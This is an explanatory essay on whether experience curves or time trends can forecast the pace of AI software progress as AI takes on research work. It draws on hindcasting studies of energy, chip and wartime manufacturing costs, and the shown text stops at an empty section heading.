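# Can experience curves forecast the pace of automated AI research?

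## What an experience curve is and what it would have to predict here

An experience curve describes how the cost of a product falls as its makers gain experience. The cost of a unit drops by about the same percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, the total quantity made to date. Engineers and economists also call this Wright's law, after Theodore Paul Wright, the American aeronautical engineer who published it in 1936. Analysts have since applied it to computer chips, solar panels and batteries.

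People who forecast AI progress have a related problem. They don't know how much faster models will improve now that AI companies keep adding research effort and AI systems do part of the research. An experience curve offers one way to estimate this, with research effort in place of factory output.

### From aircraft to batteries

Wright was director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright. According to Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences*, he apparently had in mind the mass production of cars and the dream of a family airplane. Wright plotted the cost of an airplane against its place in the production sequence. The curve fell steeply and then flattened on ordinary axes, but became a straight line on logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies a quantity instead of adding to it. He had little data, covering fewer than 150 airplanes in one case and fewer than 40 in another.

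Wright's three explanations were that workers became more proficient and met fewer disruptive changes, that the time spent setting up machines was spread over more airplanes, and that better tooling let less skilled workers do the job. Thompson (2012) points out in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that only one of these is unambiguously organisational learning. The other two fit economies of scale just as well, and Wright was careful not to call the result a learning curve.

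Boeing's production of B-17 bombers in the Second World War is a much larger example. The first five mass-produced B-17s from its Seattle plant, delivered in September 1941, took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour per airframe. By August 1944 the average was 15,316. Mishina fits the standard curve to 40 months of these data and finds that labour hours fell 27.9% with each doubling of cumulative output, though he warns that such a simple fit is statistically biased. Contrary to the curve, labour per airframe rose again as Boeing cut B-17 production in late 1944, reaching 21,357 hours in December, even though cumulative output was still growing.

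In the 1960s the idea spread from labour hours to total cost. Henderson's *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)* dates the name "experience curve" to 1966, when the Boston Consulting Group compared semiconductor prices with the industry's accumulated volume. Some prices, adjusted for inflation, fell steadily by about 25% with each doubling of that volume. Others stayed flat for long periods and then dropped steeply. The firm later told its clients that all costs fell with accumulated volume and would keep falling without limit. Thompson finds too little direct evidence for that claim.

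Solar panels became the textbook case. According to Our World in Data's *Learning curves*, the price of a watt of solar panels fell from $106 in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019, or by about 20% for each doubling of the capacity installed worldwide. Lithium-ion battery prices also fell as total installed capacity grew from 0.13 megawatt-hours in 1991, less than two electric-car battery packs, to 78,000 megawatt-hours in 2016 (Our World in Data, 2025).

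Most products do not behave like this. Bicycles, refrigerators and coal power plants have not become exponentially cheaper as companies built more of them. A forecaster therefore has to show from data that AI software follows the same pattern as solar panels.

### The formula and its rival

In symbols, the experience curve is

cost = a × Q^(−b)

where Q is cumulative production, a is the cost of the first unit and b sets how steeply cost falls. Doubling Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), whether production goes from one unit to two or from one million to two million. The percentage fall per doubling is the learning rate, equal to 1 − 2^(−b).

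With a learning rate of 20%, each doubling of cumulative output multiplies unit cost by 0.8, so 2^(−b) = 0.8 and b is about 0.32. If the first unit costs 100, the second costs 80, the fourth 64 and the eighth 51. Aircraft makers knew this case well. *An Airframe Production Function*, a RAND study of how reliable such curves are, calls it both the "Eighty Per Cent Curve" and the "Minus One-third Curve", the latter after the approximate exponent. Each successive 20% cut takes twice as many extra units as the one before, from one unit for the first doubling to 512 for the tenth.

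The formula can also be used to estimate b from data. Cumulative solar capacity grew from 0.3 megawatts in 1976 to 578,553 megawatts in 2019, which is 20.9 doublings. Over the same years the price halved 8.1 times. Dividing 8.1 by 20.9 gives b = 0.39, and so a learning rate of about 24%. Our World in Data derives 19.3% from the same numbers because of an error in its calculation. The price before each doubling was 1.31 times the price after it, and the calculation uses 0.31 as if it were b. The site's headline figure of 20% is based on an average across many studies, so the error does not affect it. Over 20 doublings, a difference of a few percentage points in the learning rate compounds to a large difference in price.

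A smaller ambiguity is whether the formula applies to the average cost of all units so far, as in Wright's version, or to the cost of the latest unit, as many later analysts use it. *Cumulative Average Formulation*, part of the US Government Accountability Office's cost-estimating guidance, gives an example of Wright's version with a 10% learning rate, in which the first 10 units cost $100 each on average, the first 20 average $90 and the first 40 average $81. Over a long production run the two versions have nearly the same slope, but they give different costs for a given unit, so a forecaster has to state which one they are using.

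The main rival to the experience curve is the time trend, a simpler formula that uses time and leaves out production. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was growing exponentially with time. According to MIT News, others generalised this observation, known as Moore's law, into a rule that any technology improves by a constant percentage each year, with the percentage differing from one technology to another. At a rate of 20% a year, a unit that costs 100 today costs 80, 64 and 51 after one, two and three years, the same numbers as in the earlier example but with years in place of doublings.

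Each rule rests on a theory of learning. If people improve a product by making it, cumulative output is the natural measure of their experience. If the stimulus to improve comes from elsewhere and simply takes time, elapsed time should predict progress as well or better. Mishina contrasts this "learning by thinking" with learning by doing. The two are seldom distinguishable in the data, because when production grows by a steady percentage, it doubles at regular intervals and both rules give the same forecast. Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply to Evolution of Technologies Beyond Transistors* credits the political scientist Devendra Sahal with pointing this out in 1979, and it helps explain why the two rules performed almost equally well in a test on 62 technologies.

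### What drives progress in AI

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives two broad reasons that AI models improve. Developers use more computation, by buying more or better chips. They also improve the software, which here means nearly everything except the hardware: the model's structure, the training method, the choice of data, and the tools and instructions that surround the finished model. An experience curve in research effort would have to predict the software improvements, since these come from research, while hardware has its own industry and cost curves.

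Researchers measure software progress by how much computation a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If a result that took 1,000 units of computation now takes 250, software efficiency has risen fourfold. Forethought cites an OpenAI analysis of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to train a model to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. For language models, it cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that efficiency doubled about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Forethought settles on a doubling time of about 6 months, partly because Epoch's figure leaves out improvements that developers make after the main training run.

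That range is wide for a quantity on which so much depends. The measure also largely misses software improvements that let a model do something new, because it tracks reductions in the computation needed to do the same thing. Forethought thinks these new capabilities may matter more. The two kinds of improvement overlap, since a developer can use an efficiency gain to train a more capable model.

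Effective compute combines both sources of progress by multiplying training computation by software efficiency. A company that uses ten times the computation with software four times as efficient has raised its effective compute 40-fold. The forecasting model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates how much effective compute an AI system would need before it could replace a company's programmers.

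With these definitions, the aircraft formula carries over directly. The computation needed for a fixed level of performance replaces cost, and cumulative research effort, meaning all the research work done on the problem so far, replaces cumulative production. The exponent b becomes the returns to research, r, which is the number of doublings of software efficiency for each doubling of cumulative effort. If r is 1, doubling the effort halves the computation needed, which is a learning rate of 50%. The 20% learning rate in the worked example corresponds to an r of 0.32.

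### AI as part of the research effort

For most of AI's history, research effort meant human work, but at the leading companies it now includes the work of AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that until June 2026 AI agents in the company's research organisation ran for less total time than people worked. By mid-August the agents put in 3.1 workdays for every human one. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue, and more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at three quarters of the harder programming tasks in inference, the running of finished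 models.

An agent's workday is not worth as much as a researcher's, so a forecaster needs a rate for converting one into the other. Labour uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the effective work of a company's researchers. With an uplift of 2, a hundred researchers do as much as two hundred would without AI. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tries to infer uplift from code output. Staff at the AI company Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so the uplift must be smaller than 8, and Kwa estimates that it is above 2 in every model he tests. All these estimates assume that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

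A more direct method is to run an experiment. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either a newer or an older Anthropic model assigned at random. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is the newer model's gain over the older one on a single task, not the uplift over working without AI.

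Making researchers faster does not speed up progress by the same amount, because they still have to wait for experiments, which need computation. OpenAI expects researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that AI does worst, and expects those tasks to become the bottleneck. For the same reason, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, treat a 1.7-fold acceleration of overall progress as a much bigger event than a 1.7-fold labour uplift.

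Their figure comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR studied internal data, interviewed staff, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Lifland and colleagues add that METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot recalculate the estimate.

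Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly matching human researchers to far exceeding them. Forecasters usually express it as the time between two milestones. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), for example, these are the full automation of coding and, later, superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all mental work. A software intelligence explosion is a takeoff that needs no additional chips. AI improves AI software, which produces better AI researchers, and progress accelerates if this feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new improvements.

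### Effort or the calendar

Suppose a company has put 100 units of effort into its software so far, and that both this total and the software's efficiency have doubled every year. An experience curve with r = 1 and a time trend of one doubling a year both fit this history perfectly. Now suppose AI triples the effective effort of each coming year.

| Year | Effort added without AI | Effort added with AI | Total effort with AI | Efficiency gain that year, experience curve | Efficiency gain that year, time trend |
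|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 300 | 400 | 4× | 2× |
| 2 | 200 | 600 | 1,000 | 2.5× | 2× |
| 3 | 400 | 1,200 | 2,200 | 2.2× | 2× |

The forecasts diverge immediately. By the end of the third year, the experience curve puts software efficiency at 22 times its starting level, compared with 8 times under the time trend. But the experience curve's yearly gains gradually fall back towards 2×. If the labour uplift jumps once and then stays constant, the company remains ahead of its old path, but its progress speeds up only temporarily. The uplift has to keep rising for the acceleration to last.

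Real companies are harder to interpret than this one because their computation has also been growing. OpenAI notes that its researchers ran more experiments in 2026 while their available computation grew significantly. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic's safety policy, which faces the same difficulty, sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration with two conditions. Progress must be twice as fast as before, and AI, rather than extra computation or other inputs, must be a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Forecasting the next few years requires knowing whether progress depends on research effort or on elapsed time when AI multiplies that effort.

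To answer the question, a forecaster has to choose measures of output and research effort, and estimate how much effort had gone in before the records begin. The forecaster then has to fit r and test the curve against a time trend on data not used in the fit. It makes sense only after that test to estimate how much AI is multiplying the effort, and to project the curve forward with better AI feeding back into research.

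## How accurate each method has been in energy, chips and manufacturing

Forecasters test a rule like the experience curve by hindcasting. They pick a past date, make a forecast using only the data up to then, and compare it with what happened. This is a harder test than checking how well the rule fits past data, because a formula with enough adjustable numbers will fit almost any history.

Suppose the records give a technology's cost and production for every year from 1980 to 2000. A hindcast could then go like this:

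1. Fit the formula to the first six years, 1980 to 1985.
2. Forecast the cost in each later year, from 1986 to 2000. A time trend needs only the date. An experience curve also needs cumulative production in each of those years, and researchers usually supply the true figures.
3. Divide each forecast by the actual cost and take the logarithm, so that a forecast twice as high as the truth counts as no worse than one half as high.
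4. Move the six-year window forward by a year and repeat until the data run out.

These 21 years of data yield 120 forecasts, but the forecasts overlap heavily, so they provide far less evidence than 120 independent tests would. Researchers have to pool many technologies to reach firm conclusions. Using the true production figures also gives the experience curve an advantage, because someone forecasting in 1985 would have had to guess future production.

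### Six formulas and 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, ran hindcasts of this kind on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy technologies and a few other products such as beer. Each series covered 10 to 39 years. For each forecast, they fitted the formulas to all earlier years instead of a fixed window.

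They compared six formulas from the literature. In the table, t is the year, Q is cumulative production and q is production in year t. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimate from the data.

| Formula | Logarithm of unit cost | What cost depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Time trend (Moore) | k − m·t | Time |
| Experience curve (Wright) | k − b·log Q | All production so far |
| Lagged experience curve | k − b·log(Q − q) | All production up to last year |
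| Goddard | k − s·log q | The current scale of production |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | k − s·log q − b·log(Q − q) | Current scale and past production |
| Nordhaus | k − m·t − b·log Q | Time and all production so far |

Nordhaus's formula, which combines the experience curve with the time trend, fitted past data well, but its forecast errors were large and erratic. Nagy and colleagues took this as a sign of overfitting and left the formula out of their final comparison.

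The other five formulas produced 37,745 forecast errors. The researchers took the square root of each logarithmic error's absolute value, because this grows roughly linearly with the number of years ahead being forecast (the horizon). For all five formulas, the line started between 0.16 and 0.19 and rose by 0.024 to 0.028 a year. The experience curve made slightly better forecasts than the others. Its errors grew more slowly than the time trend's, though the difference was borderline statistically significant. Goddard's formula did worst at short horizons, and the errors of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen's formula grew fastest.

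Nagy and colleagues summarise the result as error growth of about 2.5% a year, measured on the square root of a logarithm. In terms of costs, a typical forecast is off by about 10% after one year, 50% after ten years and a factor of nearly three after twenty. Using the highest of the five yearly growth values instead of the lowest raises the twenty-year error only from a factor of about 2.6 to one of about 3.4. Differences between technologies were roughly ten times as large as differences between formulas.

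### Sahal's identity

The near-tie has a mathematical explanation, which the previous section credited to Devendra Sahal. Suppose cumulative production grows at a steady rate g, so that after t years

Q = Q₀ × e^(gt)

where Q₀ is the starting amount and e is about 2.718. Putting this into the experience curve gives

cost = a × Q^(−b) = a × Q₀^(−b) × e^(−bgt)

Everything before the last factor is constant, so cost follows a time trend, falling exponentially at the rate b × g. Any two of the exponent b, the growth rate of production g and the yearly fall in cost determine the third.

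With a learning rate of 20%, b is 0.32. If cumulative production grows by 30% a year, g is the natural logarithm of 1.3, or 0.26. Multiplying b by g gives 0.084, so the technology gets about 8% cheaper each year. If cumulative production doubles every year, g is 0.69 and the technology gets 20% cheaper each year, because each year contains exactly one doubling.

If production has grown by a steady 30% a year while costs have fallen by 8% a year, several explanations therefore fit equally well. The learning rate could be 20%, with no separate effect of time. Costs could be falling by 8% a year regardless of production. Or the learning rate could be about 11%, with time reducing costs by another 4% a year. Statistical fitting cannot distinguish these explanations, however long the history, because the logarithm of cumulative production rises by the same amount each year. If production then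 starts doubling every year, costs will fall by 20% a year under the experience curve, 8% under the time trend and 14% under the mixture.

Nagy and colleagues checked how closely real technologies follow the identity by estimating the three quantities separately, and found close agreement. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, repeated the check with a different statistical method on 51 technologies. Here are some of their estimates, converted into percentages:

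| Technology | Yearly growth of cumulative production | Learning rate | Yearly fall in cost, from the identity | Yearly fall in cost, from the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 79% | 44% | 39% | 39% |
| DRAM memory chips | 88% | 38% | 35% | 36% |
| Hard disk drives | 84% | 47% | 43% | 45% |
| Solar panels | 37% | 23% | 11% | 11% |
| Ethylene | 12% | 31% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Primary aluminium | 10% | 13% | 1.9% | 2.2% |
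| Wind turbines | 43% | 5% | 2.5% | 3.7% |
| Milk | 0.7% | 83% | 1.8% | 2.0% |

Chips improved about three times as fast as solar panels, partly because chips have a higher learning rate and partly because chip makers expanded quickly. The match is worst for wind turbines, whose production grew unevenly.

Milk, for which the data track a measure of performance instead of cost, shows how badly a learning rate can mislead. Its experience curve implies that dairy farmers cut costs by 83% with each doubling of cumulative output, which is implausible. The rate is so high because researchers estimate that cumulative output less than doubled over the 78 years of data, so the curve attributes all the progress in that period to a fraction of a doubling. A time trend of 2% a year describes the same history more sensibly.

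Part of the problem is that the records start long after milk production began. To estimate the missing experience, Lafond and colleagues assume that production had always grown at the average rate in the data. Earlier output then equals the first recorded year's production divided by the growth rate. That adds two years' worth of production for an industry growing at 50% a year, but more than a century's worth for milk, which makes later growth in experience look very small and the learning rate very large. They call this method "largely untested".

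One might expect booms and slumps to break the lockstep between production and time, but adding up production smooths them out. Lafond and colleagues derive an approximate formula for this effect:

variance of growth in cumulative production = variance of growth in yearly production × tanh(g/2)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which for small numbers is about equal to the number itself. In an industry that grows by about 10% a year, the variance shrinks to a twentieth. If yearly production growth typically swings by 10 percentage points, growth in cumulative production swings by only about 2.

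### Putting error bars on the forecasts

A predicted price is of little use without an estimate of its likely error. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) derives error bars for the time trend and tests them on 53 technologies. It treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning it changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so if an unexpected shortage raises prices by 10% this year, the forecast for every later year also rises by 10%.

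This gives a simple formula for how errors grow:

expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Here K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The τ inside the brackets accounts for the new shocks that accumulate over the forecast. The τ²/m term accounts for error in the estimated average rate of improvement, which throws the forecast off further each year. With five past changes, this second term is the larger one for forecasts more than five years ahead.

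Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from only six years of data. Errors grew with the horizon at about the rate their formula predicts, but were about twice as large as predicted, because an unusually good or bad year tends to be followed by another of the same kind. Adding a parameter for this persistence made the predicted errors match the actual ones. However, they chose its value, 0.63, to fit those same errors, so the match is weaker evidence than if they had fixed the value in advance. Averaging estimates from the individual technologies gave 0.25, which fitted the forecast errors too poorly to pass their test.

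Solar panels cost $0.82 a watt in 2013, and the method projects that the price will fall by about 10% a year. Its median forecast for 2030 is about $0.15, with a 95% range from $0.02 to $1.14. Farmer and Lafond put the chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. The median forecast for 2019 is $0.45, somewhat above the $0.38 that Our World in Data gives for that year. That is a good forecast by the standards of the field, though the actual price is likely to fall inside a range this wide.

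Lafond and colleagues built the same kind of error bars for experience curves and again hindcast up to 20 years ahead. The two rules usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. The experience curve was slightly more accurate, mostly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare, but it had the advantage of using actual future production figures. However, Lafond and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Alberth in which the experience curve did far better. That study measured the horizon in doublings of production instead of years.

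The error formula implies that an experience curve's forecasts of AI progress would become less certain if research effort jumped, which is when forecasters would need the curve most. The curve multiplies its estimated exponent by the growth in experience, so an error in the exponent matters more when experience grows faster than it did in the past. For a forecast three years ahead, based on ten years of smooth growth, the expression in the brackets is 3 + 0.9 if experience keeps growing at its old rate, the same as for a time trend. If experience grows three times as fast, measured in doublings per year, the second term becomes nine times as large and the total rises from 3.9 to 11.1. The typical error is then about 1.7 times as large, even if the experience curve is the right model.

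### Forecasts of clean energy

These methods have had the most practical use in energy, where the competing forecasts have also been worst. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) applied experience curves with error bars to solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen from water. In hindcasts for solar, wind and batteries, most actual costs fell inside the 95% range. The electrolyser forecasts were less accurate, but their ranges were also very wide because the record was short and erratic.

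Across 2,905 projections from the large computer models that inform international climate policy, the average projected fall in the investment cost of solar power was 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, and every projection was below 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year. Over the decade, that amounted to an 80% reduction, while the average projection implied 23%. A forecast published in 2010 that used a plain experience curve came far closer to the 2020 cost than any of the models did.

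Many of those models contain experience curves, but their builders also set minimum costs and limited how quickly people could install panels. Actual costs repeatedly fell below those minimums. The models also underestimated how much solar capacity the world would build, and an experience curve predicts too little progress when its production figures are too low. These numbers and limits caused much more of the error than the experience curve formula did.

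Human experts have also done worse than simple formulas. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng and colleagues, 2021) checked forecasts made in various past years for six energy technologies against costs in 2019. Experience curves and time trends gave ranges that contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and medians that were closer to it. The experts generally gave narrower ranges than the formulas, and did so again for 2030.

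But almost all of these forecasts, whether from experts or formulas, underestimated progress. The study suggests that policy and market forces had changed the whole energy sector. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* points out that a formula fitted to past data cannot anticipate such a change, because it assumes that the past rate of change is the best guide to the future. Farmer and Lafond's much broader sample showed the opposite bias at horizons beyond 11 years, with technologies tending to improve a little more slowly than the time trend had predicted.

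Experts may be more useful when asked narrower questions. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method that Sievert and colleagues (2024) developed for new technologies with little track record. They asked experts how complex a technology's components were and how much customising they needed, then converted the answers into a range of plausible learning rates. When they tried this on solar power, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%.

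Forecasts from the big climate models have improved, but *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) still describes many published projections for solar panels and batteries as too pessimistic. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) compares about 570 scenarios from 13 models with its own forecasts. More than 85% of the solar projections were above the paper's median forecast, mainly because the models started from outdated costs that were too high. Correcting the starting costs removed most of the gap.

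### Whether learning rates stay constant

All of these forecasts assume that a technology keeps improving at its old rate, per year or per doubling. On average, that has been reasonable. Farmer and Lafond estimated the time trend from 4, 8, 12 and 16 past changes, and the forecast errors shrank each time they added data, about as much as they would if the underlying rate were constant. If rates had drifted a great deal, the older data would have made the forecasts worse.

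Baumgärtner and Farmer give a recent example of a rate that does drift. They collected about 20,000 data points on solar power in 65 countries and wind power in 68, and split the cost of building a plant into the main equipment and everything else, such as installation and permits. For solar, both parts have fallen by about 12% a year since 1990. For wind, turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs have not fallen in nearly three decades. A likely reason is that manufacturers made turbines cheaper per unit of power by making them bigger, and bigger turbines are harder to put up, while solar panels have stayed about the same size.

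A product's learning rate falls over time if one part gets cheaper and another doesn't. Suppose a wind farm costs 100, split equally between turbines and installation. Turbines get 20% cheaper with each doubling of production, while installation costs stay the same. The first doubling cuts the total cost by 10%. After five doublings, the turbines cost 16 and installation still costs 50, so the next doubling cuts the total by only 5%. After ten doublings, the next one cuts it by 2%. Someone who fitted a single curve to the early years would have found a learning rate near 10% and greatly overestimated later savings. Progress in AI research could slow in the same way if AI makes coding much cheaper but experiments still need as much computation as before.

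Splitting wind power into parts changes the forecast considerably. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect onshore wind to cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050, falling toward a floor of about $35, while solar falls to about $8. To test the wind result, they left out the latest years of data and forecast them. The forecasts agreed with the data to within statistical error.

The $8 figure comes from a time trend. Using an experience curve and plausible scenarios for how much solar capacity the world will build, Baumgärtner and Farmer get $12–15. The forecasts differ because production cannot keep growing at its present rate. At that rate, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so growth has to slow before then, and an experience curve predicts that progress will slow with it. Baumgärtner and Farmer consider the difference small compared with the uncertainty in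 either forecast, and call the choice of method "an open question".

Forecasters also have to decide whose experience counts. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) analyses electrolysers and shows that projections can differ materially even when everyone assumes the same learning rate. One analyst may pool experience from all types of electrolyser and all regions, while another counts each separately, and both choices can be defensible. Similarly, AI forecasters have to decide whether to assume that a company learns only from its own research or also from everyone else's.

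### The technologies that are missing

The technologies in these studies are not a random sample. Nagy and colleagues' database included only technologies with at least ten unbroken years of data on both price and production, which excluded products that failed within a few years. Lafond and colleagues drew mostly on experience curves that other researchers had already published, and the data for many of their chemicals come from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group, which was selling the idea of experience curves to its clients. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably has a strong bias.

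Farmer and Lafond narrowed their sample further by dropping 13 of their 66 technologies that had not clearly improved, including crude oil, petrol, corn, cane sugar and nuclear power. The cost of nuclear power had risen by about 14% a year in their data. Dropping these technologies was reasonable in a study of improving technologies, but they used each technology's full history to decide which to drop, and someone forecasting from the middle of that history would not have had all of it. Their error bars allow for technologies whose improvement sped up or slowed down, but not for the risk that a promising technology turns out not to improve.

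That risk is considerable. According to Way and colleagues, the vast majority of technologies cost about as much as they always have, after adjusting for inflation. Companies have become much better at finding and extracting fossil fuels, for example, but they have also used up the most accessible deposits, and the two effects have roughly cancelled out for more than a century. AI software has so far been one of the improving technologies, but a sample of only improving technologies cannot show how often growing difficulty eventually cancels out better research.

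The databases also contain almost no cases like the present one in AI, where research effort suddenly grows much faster than before. Lafond and colleagues kept only products whose production was growing, and in most cases it grew steadily. Nagy and colleagues write that telling the two rules apart would require enough technologies whose production did not grow by a steady percentage, and that their database has none.

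## Whether experience or the passage of time does the work

A forecaster who uses an experience curve to predict what happens when research effort suddenly triples assumes that effort causes progress. A good fit to past data does not establish this, because if effort and progress have both grown steadily, the curve will fit well even if effort contributed nothing, as Sahal's identity implies. To measure how much experience contributes, researchers need cases where production changed for reasons unrelated to cost, or where a technology improved with no production at all.

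### What a fitted learning rate picks up

Nordhaus (2014) argues in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* that fitted learning rates are usually too high. Costs can fall for reasons unrelated to an industry's own experience. Lower prices then lead customers to buy more, which raises production. An analyst who plots cost against cumulative production can therefore mistake the entire fall in cost for learning.

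In an earlier summary with the same title, Nordhaus (2011) puts the problem in terms of steady growth rates. It comes down to two equations:

p = h + b × g

g = z + ε × p

Here p is the yearly fall in cost and g is the yearly growth of production, which under steady growth is also the growth of cumulative production. The true experience exponent is b, and h is the progress that would happen without any experience. Demand would grow at the rate z if prices stayed the same, and ε is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. An analyst who fits an experience curve and ignores h will get an exponent of p/g. Solving the two equations gives

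fitted exponent = (h + b × z) / (z + ε × h)

Nordhaus gives the example of an industry with demand growth of 4% a year, outside progress of 1% a year and an ε of 1. If producers learn nothing from experience, the true exponent b is zero, but the fitted exponent is 0.2, which implies a learning rate of 13%. If b is 0.25, the fitted exponent is 0.4, which implies a learning rate of 24% when the true rate is 16%.

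The error becomes serious when production growth jumps. In the version with no learning, production grows by 5% a year and costs fall by 1% a year. If a large government order triples production growth to 15% a year, the fitted curve implies that costs will fall by 3% a year, but they will keep falling by 1%.

Demand's response to prices distorts the fitted exponent only when there is also outside progress. Without outside progress, h is zero and the fitted exponent equals b, however strongly customers react. In the extreme case where there is outside progress and demand grows only because prices fall, z is zero and the formula reduces to 1/ε. The fitted exponent then measures how customers respond to prices and contains no information about learning. AI research has a similar feedback, because better models attract customers and investors, whose money pays for more research.

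Nordhaus counts all progress except learning through production as outside progress. This includes research and development, economies of scale, fundamental inventions and knowledge from other industries. An experience curve for AI software uses research effort as the measure of experience, so it includes much of this progress. Some still comes from outside, such as ideas from other fields and, if the curve covers a single company, other companies' published research.

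Including both experience and time in the equation does not reliably separate their effects. Nordhaus tried this with productivity in American business from 1948 to 2007. Experience alone gave an exponent of 0.28. Adding a time trend raised it to 2.15, a learning rate of 77%. To fit the data, productivity would have had to decline by about 7% a year for reasons other than experience. Nordhaus also fitted experience curves to 34 industries and got a plausible exponent, between 0 and 0.5, in only four. His estimates with a time trend were almost uncorrelated with those without one.

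These results leave open whether experience matters, because the data cannot separate its effect from that of time. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, think the estimates were so unstable because production in many of Nordhaus's industries grew almost exponentially, so they looked for a period in which it did not.

### American production in the Second World War

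US defence spending rose almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942. The military bought more because of the war, not because weapons had become cheaper, and in 1943 a War Department review board wrote that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Orders later levelled off and fell. Production, cumulative production and time therefore moved together less closely than they do in peacetime. Their correlations ranged from 47% to 86%, whereas an earlier study of the chemical industry found correlations above 90%.

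Ford began making the M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached a peak of 400 a month in September, and had cut production drastically by the next spring, yet the labour needed for each car fell more or less continuously. By contrast, Mishina found that productivity at Boeing's B-17 plant stopped growing when Boeing scaled production down, but Lafond and colleagues report that this finding does not hold across their much larger sample.

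They assembled three sets of data. The first has monthly labour hours per unit for 152 series, mostly aircraft from particular plants, along with some ships and Ford products. The second has an early and a late unit cost for 523 military products, which they matched by combining two government handbooks, one of them a formerly classified document in the National Archives. The third consists of price indices for War Department contracts. For each set they estimated an equation of the form

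monthly change in log cost = −a − b × monthly change in log cumulative production

where a is the effect of time and b the effect of experience. The table converts their exponents into learning rates.

| Data | Learning rate without a time trend | Learning rate with a time trend | Monthly fall in cost from time alone | Time's share of the total fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours, 152 series | 16% | 14% | 2.2% | 33% |
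| Unit costs, 523 products | 7% | 4% | 0.4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, 7 branches | 12% | 7% | 0.4% | 54% |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and time contributed about equally. Leaving time out would have inflated the estimated experience exponent by about 17% in the first dataset and 78% in the other two. With both experience and time in the equation, the current scale of production made almost no difference.

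The result for labour hours is the most robust of the three. In the contract data, the effect of experience is not statistically significant once the equation includes time, and it disappears if each branch can have its own time trend. The results also depend on guesses about experience from before the war. American companies built about 60,000 planes before the war and about 300,000 during it, so for the unit-cost data the researchers credited every aircraft model with prior experience equal to 20% of its wartime output. Other assumptions often gave time a larger role, but only implausible ones raised its share above about 70%.

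It is also unclear what "time" stands for. A fall of 2.2% a month is more than 20% a year, which is far too fast for the general advance of technology to explain. Factories were acquiring more machinery during these years, which probably explains some of the fall. Military research was also growing very fast, but Lafond and colleagues could not tell how much it contributed because they lacked monthly figures for each product. The wartime data are good evidence that a surge in production lowers costs, but they don't isolate the effect of a surge in research.

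If AI software behaved like these products, its progress after a jump in effort would fall between the predictions of the two rules. In the first section's example, AI triples a company's yearly research effort, and efficiency after three years rises 22-fold under the experience curve and 8-fold under the time trend. If experience and time had each accounted for half of the earlier progress, the gain would be about 13-fold.

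### Equipment, quality and research

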